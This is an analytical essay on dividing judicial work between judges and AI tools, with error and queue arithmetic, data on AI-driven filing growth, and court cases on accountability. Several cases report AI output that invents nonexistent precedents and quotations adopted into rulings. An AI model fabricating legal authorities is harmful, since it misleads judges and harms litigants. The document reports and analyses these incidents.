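Suppose the judge awards £180 for the scorched worktop, and the software flags the figure because similar awards are usually around £150. The judge may have made a mistake, such as using the wrong age for the worktop. The software may also be wrong, perhaps because it compared a stone worktop with laminate ones. Or both figures may be defensible. Models have also tended to be stricter than judges in experiments, so the software may flag a ruling only because the judge was lenient for a good reason.

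A link to the invoice that gives the worktop's age helps the judge tell these explanations apart, because the judge can check it, whereas a flag reading "outside the usual range" doesn't help. A bad flag can sway even a judge who decided before seeing it, as happened to participants in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment.

How often the judge should give way depends on how often each of them is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge gets a share *a* of cases wrong, the machine gets a share *b* wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The judge is then the one who is wrong in this share of their disagreements:

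*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

If the judge and the machine are each wrong 10% of the time, the judge is wrong in half of their disagreements. If the judge is wrong only 4% of the time, and the machine still 10%, the judge is wrong in 27% of them. A good judge should therefore reject most of this machine's flags, and a manager would be mistaken to treat those rejections as a bad sign.

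### Why the mistakes need to be independent

A machine can catch a judge's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong, and a machine deciding the same cases also gets 100 wrong. The table compares a machine whose mistakes are unrelated to the judges' with one that makes 60 of the same mistakes.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Machine repeats 60 mistakes |
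| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only the judge wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only the machine wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Cases in which they agree | 82% | 92% |

Both machines are equally accurate, but the first flags 90 of the judges' mistakes and the second only 40. If judges correct 80% of the mistakes that a machine flags and change correct rulings after 10% of its false alarms, the first machine leaves 37 wrong rulings and the second leaves 72. The second machine would probably look better in a pilot, because it agrees with judges more often and raises fewer false alarms.

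A model that learns from past rulings is likely to resemble the second machine. If judges have routinely undervalued tenants' photographs, the model will learn to do so too, and its output will match the next ruling that undervalues them. Lim and Akdemir describe a feedback loop in which software recommends verdicts like those it learned from, and the resulting rulings reinforce the pattern. Missing cases make this worse. Chinese courts don't publish every judgment and may leave out controversial ones, so the training data may lack rulings that would show a different approach to be reasonable.

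Insight's birth-date check avoids this problem because the date comes from the agency's records, not from earlier decisions. Arithmetic, filing deadlines and the text of a statute are similarly independent of earlier decisions. A court could also train a model on a separate panel's decisions instead of the original rulings. If one model helped draft a ruling, a different one should check it, although models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

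Ho and Martin give an example of a machine and a judge making different mistakes. For a 2010 dissent, the US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer compiled a 43-page appendix of federal officials whom the president could remove only for cause. STARA, a research tool built at Stanford, repeated the search in under an hour. It found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight others who plausibly belonged there. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. Both lists were incomplete, but combining them would have produced a better one.

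A model can also miss the same things as a judge because both read the parties' arguments. When Ho and Martin had a model write questions for an appeal hearing, it gave each issue about as much attention as the lawyers had. Judges often use hearings to ask about what the lawyers left out. If neither the landlord nor the tenant mentions a relevant statute, a checker that reads only their submissions may miss it along with the judge.

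Courts can look for shared mistakes before they rely on a checker. Ho and Martin propose a secure testing environment, run by the judiciary, where judges could give several models the same question and compare the answers with ordinary research and known outcomes. The environment would record which version of a model produced each answer, and it could start with public documents only. Stanford runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people, and its model fees are in the tens of thousands of dollars a month.

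A court could test models as checkers by giving them old judgments in which an appeal court later identified a specific mistake, and counting how many of those mistakes they find and how many false alarms they raise. Some models may have been trained on the appeal decisions, so the court should also test the models on unpublished drafts with mistakes added on purpose.

### Consistency and the freedom to depart

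Checks can make justice less dependent on which judge hears a case. Two people with the same back injury shouldn't get different rulings because different judges heard their claims. A well-known 1978 study attributed wide differences between Social Security judges largely to subjective factors, and those differences have persisted. The Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General returned to the problem in *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025).

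A check can promote consistency without showing judges what their colleagues would have awarded. Insight tests whether a decision follows the rules and is internally consistent. The agency also built a model to predict claimants' chances of winning. It used the predictions to move strong cases up the queue, but withheld them from the people deciding the cases to avoid influencing their decisions. By contrast, Faxin shows judges the usual range of outcomes and warns them when a ruling falls outside it.

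If a superior sees the machine's warning, the judge has a personal reason to defer to it. Chinese courts evaluate judges partly on how many cases they close, how often higher courts reverse them and how well they follow higher-court guidance, so Lim and Akdemir suggest that conforming may be a rational career strategy. In the example with unrelated mistakes, suppose judges under supervision accept 90% of the machine's correct warnings but also 60% of its false alarms. They then make 73 wrong rulings, compared with 37 for the judges who felt free to disagree. If they always defer, all the final rulings match the machine's and 100 are wrong, the same number as without any check.

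Supervised judges may also appear to comply with the software while working around it. Lim and Akdemir say that researchers have barely examined how often this happens. If the system flags anything over £180 for a worktop, a judge who thinks it is worth £200 could award £180 and add £20 for a doubtful scratch. Or the judge could exaggerate the damage so that the software picks cases with higher awards for comparison. Either way, the ruling becomes a less honest account of the case, and the software later learns from it.

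The law may also develop more slowly. The first judge to accept a new argument will always look like an outlier. Suppose one judge in ten comes to believe that a landlord who never inspected the kitchen should not recover for the worktop. If warnings persuade half of them to follow the majority, only one ruling in twenty will reflect the new view. The next version of the software will then treat that view as even more unusual, and appeal courts will have fewer chances to consider it. The range of awards can narrow in the same way if judges keep well inside the usual range, even though worktops vary as much as before.

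Judges in common law countries such as England can explain why an earlier case doesn't apply. According to Lim and Akdemir, the Chinese algorithms look for similar patterns rather than the legal reasoning behind a decision, so a good explanation wouldn't necessarily prevent a warning. Newer language models can read the reasons, which should help. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted in The Decoder, worries more broadly that technology companies will erode judicial power. A company that decides which cases count as similar has some influence over every judge who receives a warning.

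Judges already have to give reasons, so asking them to explain why they departed from the machine's result is not a problem in itself. But a court should ask for those reasons in the ruling, where the parties can read them and an appeal court can assess them. A private memo to a manager gives judges a reason to avoid departing from the machine's result, and the losing party cannot challenge it.

### When only the judge sees the result

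If nobody else sees the flag, the judge can reject it without risking a promotion and can ask the software more revealing questions. Dominguez Braswell would like a system that records a judge's first reaction to a case and reminds the judge of it before the ruling. It could also look for patterns in the judge's earlier decisions, such as always believing inventory firms over tenants. Few judges would want their managers to have that information. Dominguez Braswell would phrase these prompts as questions, so that the judge stays in control, and would give the records the same protection as a judge's notes. The system would need testing, because reminding judges of a first reaction could reinforce it.

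Even if a judge hides the result of a check from colleagues, the company that runs the model may keep the judge's prompts. Ho and Martin point out that an AI company with a case before the court could use such prompts to adjust its strategy. They want contracts that forbid the company from keeping the prompts or training on them.

If flags are kept private, a judge can dismiss a correct one and nobody will find out. A court could count flags and corrections across all its judges without recording names, and use planted mistakes to measure how often judges ignore good advice. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers could promise not to use such data to evaluate staff. These measures still wouldn't tell a tenant who lost that the software had flagged the ruling against her, though she has the most to gain from knowing. But if courts had to disclose every flag, some judges would probably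 stop running the check.

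## Which division of work leaves the fewest mistakes and the shortest wait?

To compare the allocations, suppose a court receives 10,000 deposit disputes, and that judges and the machine would each get 10% of them wrong if they decided them all alone. Because the two are equally accurate overall, any difference in the results comes from how the court divides the work. The other rates below are invented too, and the ranking depends heavily on some of them.

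### The same 10,000 cases under each design

If judges decide all *N* cases and their error rate is *j*, they make *N* × *j* wrong rulings. With an error rate of 10%, that is 1,000 wrong rulings after 10,000 hearings.

For triage, the earlier formula adds the machine's mistakes on the easy cases it keeps to the judges' mistakes on the rest:

*N* × [*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *h*]

If the machine keeps 70% of 10,000 cases (*c*) and gets 5% of those wrong (*r*), and judges get 15% of the other 3,000, the hard ones, wrong (*h*), the total is 350 + 450 = 800 mistakes.

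For sign-off, the earlier formula adds the bad drafts that judges miss to the good drafts that they spoil:

*N* × [*m* × (1 − *k*) + (1 − *m*) × *s*]

If the machine drafts 10,000 rulings and gets 10% of them wrong (*m*), and judges correct half of the wrong drafts (*k*) but introduce mistakes into 1% of the right ones (*s*), the final rulings include 500 mistakes the judges missed and 90 they introduced, for a total of 590 wrong rulings.

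A machine-first design with fresh review leaves three kinds of mistake: wrong rulings that nobody appeals, wrong rulings that the appeal judge repeats, and right rulings that the appeal judge overturns.

*N* × [*m* × (1 − *a*) + *m* × *a* × *e* + (1 − *m*) × *b* × *e*]

In the earlier appeal example, losers appeal a share *a* = 20% of wrong rulings and *b* = 3% of right ones, and the appeal judge errs at rate *e* = 10%. If the first round produces 1,000 wrong rulings and 9,000 right ones, 800 of the wrong rulings are never appealed and the appeal judge mistakenly upholds another 20. The judge also overturns 27 right rulings, which brings the total to 847 mistakes.

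For a second opinion, the starting point is the judges' own mistakes. The court subtracts those that the machine flags and the judge fixes, then adds right rulings that a false alarm persuades the judge to change:

*N* × [*j* × (1 − *f* × *g*) + (1 − *j*) × *u* × *v*]

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 rulings are wrong. The machine flags 60% of the wrong rulings (*f*) and judges correct half of those (*g*), which leaves 700 wrong. The machine also flags 10% of the right rulings (*u*) and judges wrongly overturn 2% of those (*v*), which adds 18 mistakes, for a total of 718.

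| Design | Wrong rulings | Work for judges | Judge hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges alone | 1,000 | 10,000 hearings | 5,000 |
| Triage | 800 | 3,000 hearings | 1,500 |
| Sign-off | 590 | 10,000 reviews | 1,667 |
| Machine-first, fresh appeal | 847 | 470 hearings | 235 |
| Second opinion | 718 | 10,000 hearings, 1,500 rereadings | 5,250 |

The last column allows half an hour for a hearing and ten minutes for reviewing a draft or rereading a flagged ruling.

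Sign-off leaves the fewest mistakes, and machine-first rulings take the least of the judges' time. The second opinion is the only design that takes more hours than judges working alone, but it prevents 282 mistakes with 250 extra hours, or less than an hour per mistake.

Triage improves on judges alone because it gives the machine and the judges the cases each handles better. Unlike in the other arrangements, nobody checks anybody else's work. Judges err in 10% of all cases and 15% of the hard ones, so they must get about 7.9% of the easy ones wrong. By the same arithmetic, the machine would get about 21.7% of the hard cases wrong. If the machine were only as good as judges on the easy cases, triage would still save 3,500 hours but would leave 1,000 wrong rulings.

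### How much depends on noticing the mistake

Sign-off comes first in the table because its figure is based on judges catching half of the machine's mistakes. If they catch only 10%, 990 wrong rulings remain. At 9%, their reviews don't reduce the number of wrong rulings at all, because judges introduce as many mistakes as they correct. The result for machine-first rulings similarly depends on how many wrong rulings the losers appeal.

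| Share of wrong rulings that judges catch, or that losers appeal | Wrong after sign-off | Wrong after machine-first with fresh appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 990 | 937 |
| 20% | 890 | 847 |
| 30% | 790 | 757 |
| 50% | 590 | 577 |
| 70% | 390 | 397 |

Machine-first rulings leave as few as 590 mistakes only if losers appeal about 49% of the wrong ones. But the two columns are close at any given percentage, so the choice between the designs depends on whether a judge with many drafts to review is more likely to notice a mistake than a loser with money at stake. Nobody appears to have measured how often judges notice mistakes in draft rulings, and the platforms' complaint figures don't show how often losers notice them. As a rough guide, the people in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment reached the right answer between 34% and 43% of the time after seeing a wrong rating. Judges who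 did equally well would leave between 660 and 750 mistakes, which is fewer than triage leaves in this example but not always fewer than a second opinion does.

The spoiling rate deserves as much attention as the catch rate. Right drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so each one-point rise in the spoiling rate adds 90 mistakes, enough to cancel a nine-point rise in the catch rate.

The examples so far have used a machine that is as accurate as the judges. With the other rates unchanged, sign-off leaves fewer mistakes than judges alone as long as the machine gets fewer than about 18% of cases wrong. Machine-first rulings lose that advantage at about 12%, because so few of the machine's mistakes reach a judge. A second opinion is safer for a court that doesn't know how accurate its machine is. If the flags turn out to be useless, and judges are free to ignore them and learn to do so, the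 court is back at 1,000 mistakes and has wasted some time.

Courts can also combine the designs. If the parties to the 7,000 easy cases can appeal, and do so at the same rates as before, triage leaves 757 mistakes instead of 800 but requires about 270 more hearings. Sign-off could take less time if judges gave their full attention to only part of each draft. In their peer-review experiment, Tan and colleagues found that simple rules for choosing which aspects to give to a person predicted the final score about as well as more elaborate ones. A court might not need a sophisticated system to decide where its judges should look, but it would need records of where the drafts usually go wrong.

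### Who is left with the mistakes

When human judges decide every case, a litigant's risk of a mistaken ruling depends partly on which judge hears the case. Each of the other designs concentrates the remaining mistakes on particular people.

Under triage, 350 of the 800 mistakes happen in cases that looked easy. They affect people whose dispute looks routine but isn't, such as a tenant whose standard-looking agreement has one unusual clause. Under sign-off, most of the 590 mistakes come from drafts whose faults a judge couldn't see by reading them, so they tend to harm the party whose evidence the machine left out. Another 90 people had a correct draft in their favour until a judge changed it.

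A second opinion leaves 700 mistakes uncorrected. The machine never flagged 400 of them, probably because it tends to make the same mistakes as the judges. It flagged the other 300, but the judges trusted the original rulings and kept them.

Machine-first rulings have the most lopsided effects. Suppose 500 of the machine's 1,000 wrong rulings go against landlords and 500 against tenants. Landlords appeal 35% of the wrong rulings against them and tenants only 5%, which averages out at the same 20%. Landlords are also seven times as likely to appeal against a right ruling. Appeals remove 153 mistakes overall, but tenants as a group gain nothing. The number of landlords who wrongly lose falls from 500 to 346, while the number of tenants who wrongly lose goes from 500 to 501. Tenants' appeals rescue about 22 of them, but landlords' unjustified appeals succeed against about 24 others.

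### One model and the same mistake many times

One model's mistakes also tend to be more alike than those of fifty judges, even if the totals are the same. One judge may undervalue photographs while another miscalculates the age of carpets, so a tenant who loses unfairly before one judge might well have won before another. If a single model undervalues photographs, it does so in every case where photographs matter.

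Whether mistakes are independent matters most to people who go to court repeatedly. Suppose 10,000 people each have three disputes over the years, and the court gets 10% of the 30,000 cases wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 2,710 people suffer at least one, but only about ten wrongly lose all three cases. If the error rate is still 10% but one model always misjudges the same people, perhaps those who pay their rent in cash and have no bank records, then 1,000 people wrongly lose all three cases and the other 9,000 never suffer a mistake.

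Researchers call the use of one system for every decision algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal argument that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) then introduced a measure of how far systems built from the same components reject the same people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of a model shared across institutions as "perfectly correlated". This slightly overstates the case for language models, which sometimes give different answers to the same file, but a flaw in how a model weighs evidence will still recur far more often than it would by chance.

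*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using a single algorithm raises the risk of systematic exclusion, and finds that considerations of personal agency point both ways, since a shared system can make it harder for people to improve their prospects but can also be too easy to game. The worry about exclusion seems stronger in hiring than in court. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software can try another employer, so it matters whether both use the same software. A tenant has only one court for a given dispute, whatever model the court next door uses. Gaming is still a serious problem in court, because a letting agent that files 500 claims a year can learn which style of inventory the model accepts, while a tenant with one claim can't.

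A court could spread its mistakes across different people by using several models. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning*, many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. Assigning one of them at random would reproduce some of the variety among judges, including the unfairness of a result that depends on which one a person gets. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, which would limit the benefit. Models that share a developer or a base design are also more alike, so the court should at least buy from different companies.

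A court can at least correct repeated mistakes together, as with the misread invoice dates. Suppose 400 of the machine's 1,000 wrong rulings come from a single fault. Losers appeal 80 of them, and someone should notice the fault by the twentieth reversal for the same reason. If the court then finds and corrects the 320 that nobody appealed, machine-first rulings leave 527 mistakes instead of 847. Under sign-off, mistakes would fall from 590 to 390, but only if judges reported the fault instead of just fixing it draft by draft.

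### Why small changes in capacity have large effects on waiting

The simplest model of a queue makes the average time from filing to decision depend only on spare capacity:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A simple queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random, that a single judge takes them in order, that some take longer than others, and that the judge can decide more cases than arrive. The average time in months from a case's arrival to its decision is then 1 divided by the difference between the number of cases the judge can decide each month and the number that arrive. If 95 cases arrive each month and the judge can decide 100, the average is 1/5, or 0.2 months, which is about six days. If software raises capacity to 106, close to the uncertain 6.3% estimate for JudgeGPT, the average falls by more than half, to 1/11, or 0.09 months.

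If filings also rise by 6%, to 100.7 a month, the average wait goes back up to 0.19 months and nearly all of the benefit is lost. Without the software, the judge would receive more cases than 100 slots could handle, and the queue would keep growing indefinitely.

Longer cases have the same effect as more cases. If each dispute takes 6% more of the judge's time, perhaps because both sides now file longer documents, capacity drops from 106 back to 100. If the court also gets 6% more cases, its queue grows even with the software.

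Many tribunals are already past the point where the formula works. *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow* (Harris) reports that employment tribunals in Britain received 50,000 single claims in 2025/26 and disposed of 26,000. At the end of March 2026 they had 64,000 open, which would take about two and a half years to clear at that rate if no new claims arrived. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that the backlog has since reached a record 70,000. The tribunals would have to nearly double their output just to stop it growing, so a tool that makes judges 6% faster would hardly be noticeable.

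Elsewhere the gap is smaller. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Rising demand has pushed tribunal backlogs record levels* estimates that about 13% more sitting days over four years could have offset the rise in social security appeals. The figure was 21% for special educational needs and around 35% for immigration and asylum. Tribunals have resolved a broadly stable number of cases per sitting day in recent years, so the institute attributes the growing backlogs mainly to demand.

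### Is AI bringing more cases to court?

The most detailed evidence comes from US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined about 4.6 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers were involved in about 11% of filings between 2005 and 2022, and in 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in cases where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as consumer credit and foreclosure. Patent and securities cases barely changed. A later count in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) found 29,323 cases involving people without lawyers in 2026 as of May.

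The length of the queue depends more on the total number of cases than on the share without lawyers, and estimates of how much the total has grown differ widely. Shah and Levy put total filings in fiscal 2025 at 14.4% above the average before generative AI. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that average quarterly filings rose by only 2.9% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 54.7%, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly. The two studies used different data and baselines, and Cohen-Sasson's average includes the early months when few people used chatbots. In the queue example with a capacity of 106, a 2.9% rise in filings would lengthen the wait from 0.09 to 0.12 months. A 14.4% rise would push filings above the court's capacity, and the backlog would keep growing.

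Cases also generate more paperwork on average. Shah and Levy counted the entries that courts record in a case's first 180 days, such as motions, responses and orders. By the second quarter of 2025, the average had risen 38% in cases without lawyers, from 16.9 to 23.3, and 23% in cases with lawyers. Yet cases were not taking longer to finish. The courts may have had spare capacity, or cases may spend much of their time waiting for the parties rather than the judge.

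Shah and Levy don't claim that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, which left no group without access for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* dates the upward trend to 2021, before ChatGPT, and suggests that household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law pushed people into court. It also notes that filings without lawyers rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, when chatbots can't have been responsible. These causes are plausible but don't fit the timing especially well, because the share of cases without lawyers was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023 and then jumped to 14.5% and 16.8%.

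Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to get around the lack of a comparison group by using prisoners' petitions, since prisoners presumably have little access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to those petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. This rules out causes that affect all federal litigants alike, but not debt, which pushes people outside prison into court much more than people inside.

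The text of the complaints shows that people are using AI, but not whether they would have sued without it. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 1% of sampled federal complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. The same researchers warn that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of those complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their estimate against filings that contained invented cases, which only AI was likely to have produced.

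Outside the United States, the evidence is mostly rising caseloads and judges' impressions. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, courts in England and Wales received 2,630 applications for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. At that rate, the total for the year would be 5,260, or 44% more than in 2025. (The paper gives 36%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The judge in charge of the Administrative Court suspects that people without lawyers are filing with the help of AI, but Guy and Tomlinson point out that these caseloads have risen and fallen for many reasons. Tribunals received 12% more cases in April to June 2026 than a year earlier but disposed of only 3% more, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026). Social security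 appeals rose by 55%. Employment judges also blame AI for longer and more complex submissions, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*.

Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, expected its workload to have grown by over 70% in three years. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) lists generative AI as one cause, along with a long shift from collective to individual disputes. New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal, which hears cases much like the deposit dispute, reports a similar pattern, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026). This is slightly surprising, because in Zhang and colleagues' model, AI should matter less where a claim needs only a short form.

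On this evidence, AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise in cases without lawyers, though nobody has a reliable figure. A court that plans to use AI to shorten its queue should expect litigants to use AI too.

### Where each design moves the queue

We can also apply the queue formula to each design. Suppose again that 95 cases arrive each month and that the judge has 50 hours, enough for 100 half-hour hearings. In the second column of the table, the judge keeps those hours. In the third, the court changes them until the judge is busy 95% of the time, as in the original example.

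| Design | Average wait for the judge, same hours | Average wait for the judge, 95% busy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges alone | 0.2 months | 0.2 months |
| Triage | 0.01 months | 0.67 months |
| Sign-off | 0.005 months | 0.2 months |
| Machine-first, fresh appeal | 0.01 months | 4.3 months |
| Second opinion | 4.2 months | 0.2 months |

If the court keeps all its judge hours, the wait falls from six days to less than half a day with triage, sign-off or machine-first rulings, but rises to more than four months with a second opinion. Rereading 15% of the rulings adds an average of only a minute and a half to each case, but the judge already had almost no time to spare. A court that wants to check its rulings should therefore add judge hours first, and 5% more would bring the wait back to six days.

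The last column shows that courts using AI to save money could make some people wait longer. Under triage, the judge would now hear about 28 cases a month and need only 15 hours. But even a small queue moves slowly when the judge has little spare time, and people with hard cases would wait 20 days instead of six. Under the machine-first design, four or five people would appeal each month and wait more than four months. The average wait across all 95 litigants would still be 0.2 months in both designs, so it would hide these delays, as the average could in the visa example.

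Triage looks well suited to the recent growth in filings, which Shah and Levy found mainly in simple kinds of case. They suggest a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. But the software has to recognise which cases are simple. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cite much more law than others, although judges dismiss them more often (61.1% compared with 53.6%). If extra citations made 1,000 of the 7,000 easy deposit cases look hard, the judges' caseload would rise by a third, from 3,000 to 4,000.

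With sign-off, extra filings may not lengthen the queue, because a judge who falls behind can sign faster. If the catch rate drops from 50% to 40% as a result, the court issues 100 more wrong rulings in every 10,000, with no increase in its reported delays. A court using sign-off should therefore track the minutes judges spend on each draft as closely as waiting times. In the machine-first design, the extra work comes at the appeal stage, where tools that write appeals could raise the number of hearings from 470 to well over 1,000.

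The Fair Work Commission is developing its own AI tool to do a first check of workplace agreements between employers and employees, looking for missing information and possible legal problems. Specialist staff review the results, and a member of the commission still decides. The tool may save time, but much of the growth in the commission's caseload has been in individual disputes such as unfair dismissal, which the tool doesn't handle. A bill introduced in June 2026 would let the commission decide some matters from written documents alone and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims, according to *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026).

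Courts can also cut the work in each case without giving any of the judging to a machine. Sir Colin Birss, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in November 2026, proposes limiting people without lawyers to perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they like. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reports that one such litigant had recently filed a 300-page argument. Birss also said AI often helps people make more relevant points than they would without it. If a page limit saved a judge two minutes of reading in a half-hour case, capacity would rise from 100 to about 107, slightly more than in the JudgeGPT example.

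## Who answers for a wrong decision?

Suppose a machine's draft leaves out a tenant's photograph of the kitchen, the judge signs it, and the tenant wrongly loses £150. The tenant may want an explanation, a corrected ruling, discipline for whoever was careless, and compensation. These correspond to four parts of accountability, and the same person isn't always responsible for all four. A judge, for example, gives reasons for a ruling but almost never pays compensation for a wrong one.

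| Allocation | Gives reasons | Corrects mistakes | Faces discipline | Pays for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Judge for the ruling, no one for the routing | Court, if it audits the queues | No one for the routing | No one |
| Sign-off | Judge | Appeal court | Judge | No one |
| Machine-first ruling | No one until a party appeals | Appeal judge, or the court if it finds a repeated fault | No one | No one |
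| Second opinion | Judge for the ruling, often no one for the flag | Judge, then appeal court | Judge | No one |

These entries describe the usual position, which a law or contract could change. The software supplier isn't in the table because it normally answers only to the court that bought the software.

*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes a small system already used in England in which a machine decides first. When a defendant in the online money claims service admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments. Either party can ask a judge to reconsider. If the algorithm orders £40 a month and the debtor can afford only £20, a judge can correct the figure, but until then no person has given reasons for it. Publishing the formula would help because the debtor could check the arithmetic, but a language model ruling on a scorched worktop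 has no such formula to publish.

### A South African judgment that cited a nonexistent case

An acting judge in South Africa, a lawyer sitting temporarily, refused a father's request to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one, and later ordered that they stay at the private school while he tried to appeal. The father challenged that order, and his lawyers pointed out errors in the judgment behind it. Some citations led to unrelated cases, some quotations mixed passages from different judgments, and one case, which the acting judge cited in five paragraphs, did not exist. Both sides agreed on 11 errors, though the table in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) lists 12.

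All three appeal judges left the order in place. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. That statement is hypothetical and neither colleague joined it, so later courts don't have to follow it.

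Opperman didn't need to know how the acting judge had written the judgment. She applied the real cases to the facts herself and reached the same result. But the errors had already hurt the mother's junior lawyer. The acting judge had written that this lawyer supplied some of the references, when she had supplied none of the wrong ones. The appeal cleared her, after what Opperman called "much strife".

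Discipline was harder to arrange because the constitutional procedure for removing a judge covers only permanent judges, although the body that handles complaints against judges has heard some about acting ones. Not reappointing an acting judge is easy, but it leaves no public finding and lets them go on practising law. Opperman therefore sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and keeps its power over them after a temporary appointment ends. A court that hired temporary judges to sign machine drafts and clear a backlog could have the same difficulty disciplining them.

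### Should the faulty ruling stand?

Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had taken a much stricter approach in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), a dispute over a bank loan. An insolvency tribunal had ruled for the bank and cited six precedents. Three did not exist, and the other three were real cases with invented paragraphs. An appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing. The Supreme Court held that a ruling based on such material is "no decision", whether or not the material affected the result, and set both rulings aside.

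This rule is easy to apply, because anyone can look up a citation, and it gives judges a strong reason to check. But it can punish the wrong party. The bank said that its lawyers had not cited the fake cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank still lost an order it had held for almost two years, and the tribunal must decide the bank's 2023 application again. The Supreme Court also told India's Bar Council to prepare disciplinary rules for lawyers who submit fake precedents, but ordered nothing similar for tribunal members. The rule also would not cover a judge who let a machine decide an entire case using real precedents.

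A judge in Oristano, Sardinia, ruled against a company and left part of a chatbot's reply in the text of the ruling. In that passage, the chatbot offered to write a judgment-style paragraph that followed the approach the judge wanted. An Italian appeal court asked whether the judge had delegated the decision. The fullest account is Niezalezna.pl's *Sędzia korzystał z AI?* (2026), a Polish report based on the Italian newspaper *Il Messaggero*. It calls the judge a justice of the peace, while L'Unione Sarda's *L’AI indossa la toga* (2026) attributes the ruling to the Oristano tribunal.

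The appeal court in Cagliari upheld the ruling. It held that the pasted text proved a conversation with a chatbot but did not by itself prove that the judge had let the chatbot interpret the law, assess the evidence or make the final decision. That is a fair reading, since the chatbot's reply suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach, but the judge could have chosen it on the chatbot's advice a few messages earlier. Only the full conversation would show whether that happened, and a losing party will rarely have it. Courts could require judges to keep these conversations and let appeal judges inspect them in private.

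The company has taken the case to Italy's top court, the Court of Cassation. In a separate case from Catania, the parties asked the court to have its most senior panel consider the risks of AI-drafted rulings. In October 2026 the court postponed that case for procedural reasons and took no position, according to Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi*.

Opperman's approach looks best for the parties. The father got a decision based on real law without having to prove how the acting judge had worked, and the mother didn't have to start again. Under the Indian rule, the order keeping the children in their school would have ended in the middle of the school year. Deciding the case afresh takes more of the appeal court's time, but such cases should be rare if judges check their citations.

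### Suing the judge

Yona's *No Can Sue* describes how T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family case, tried to hold Judge Mari Parlade personally liable. Parlade had denied five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a heading that local rules required. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that AI had reviewed the motions and that Parlade had not checked the result.

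A federal court dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026. A US judge has absolute immunity for judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless the judge clearly lacks all jurisdiction. To decide whether an act is judicial, the court considers whether it is a normal judicial function, took place in the judge's chambers, and concerned a case before the judge, and whether the judge was acting in an official capacity. None of these factors depends on who did the thinking, so Phillips's claim that Parlade had delegated the entire decision made no difference.

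The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. The capital letters are weak evidence, since a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

Immunity protects judges so that they can be "free in thought and independent in judgment", in the words of an 1827 English case that Meliniotis quotes. Phillips could reasonably reply that a judge who delegates everything has no independent judgment to protect. But many losing parties would accuse their judge of delegating if that removed immunity, and courts would have to investigate how the judge reached the decision each time. An appeal is a better way to correct the ruling, though it doesn't compensate anyone for the months they spent under a wrong one.

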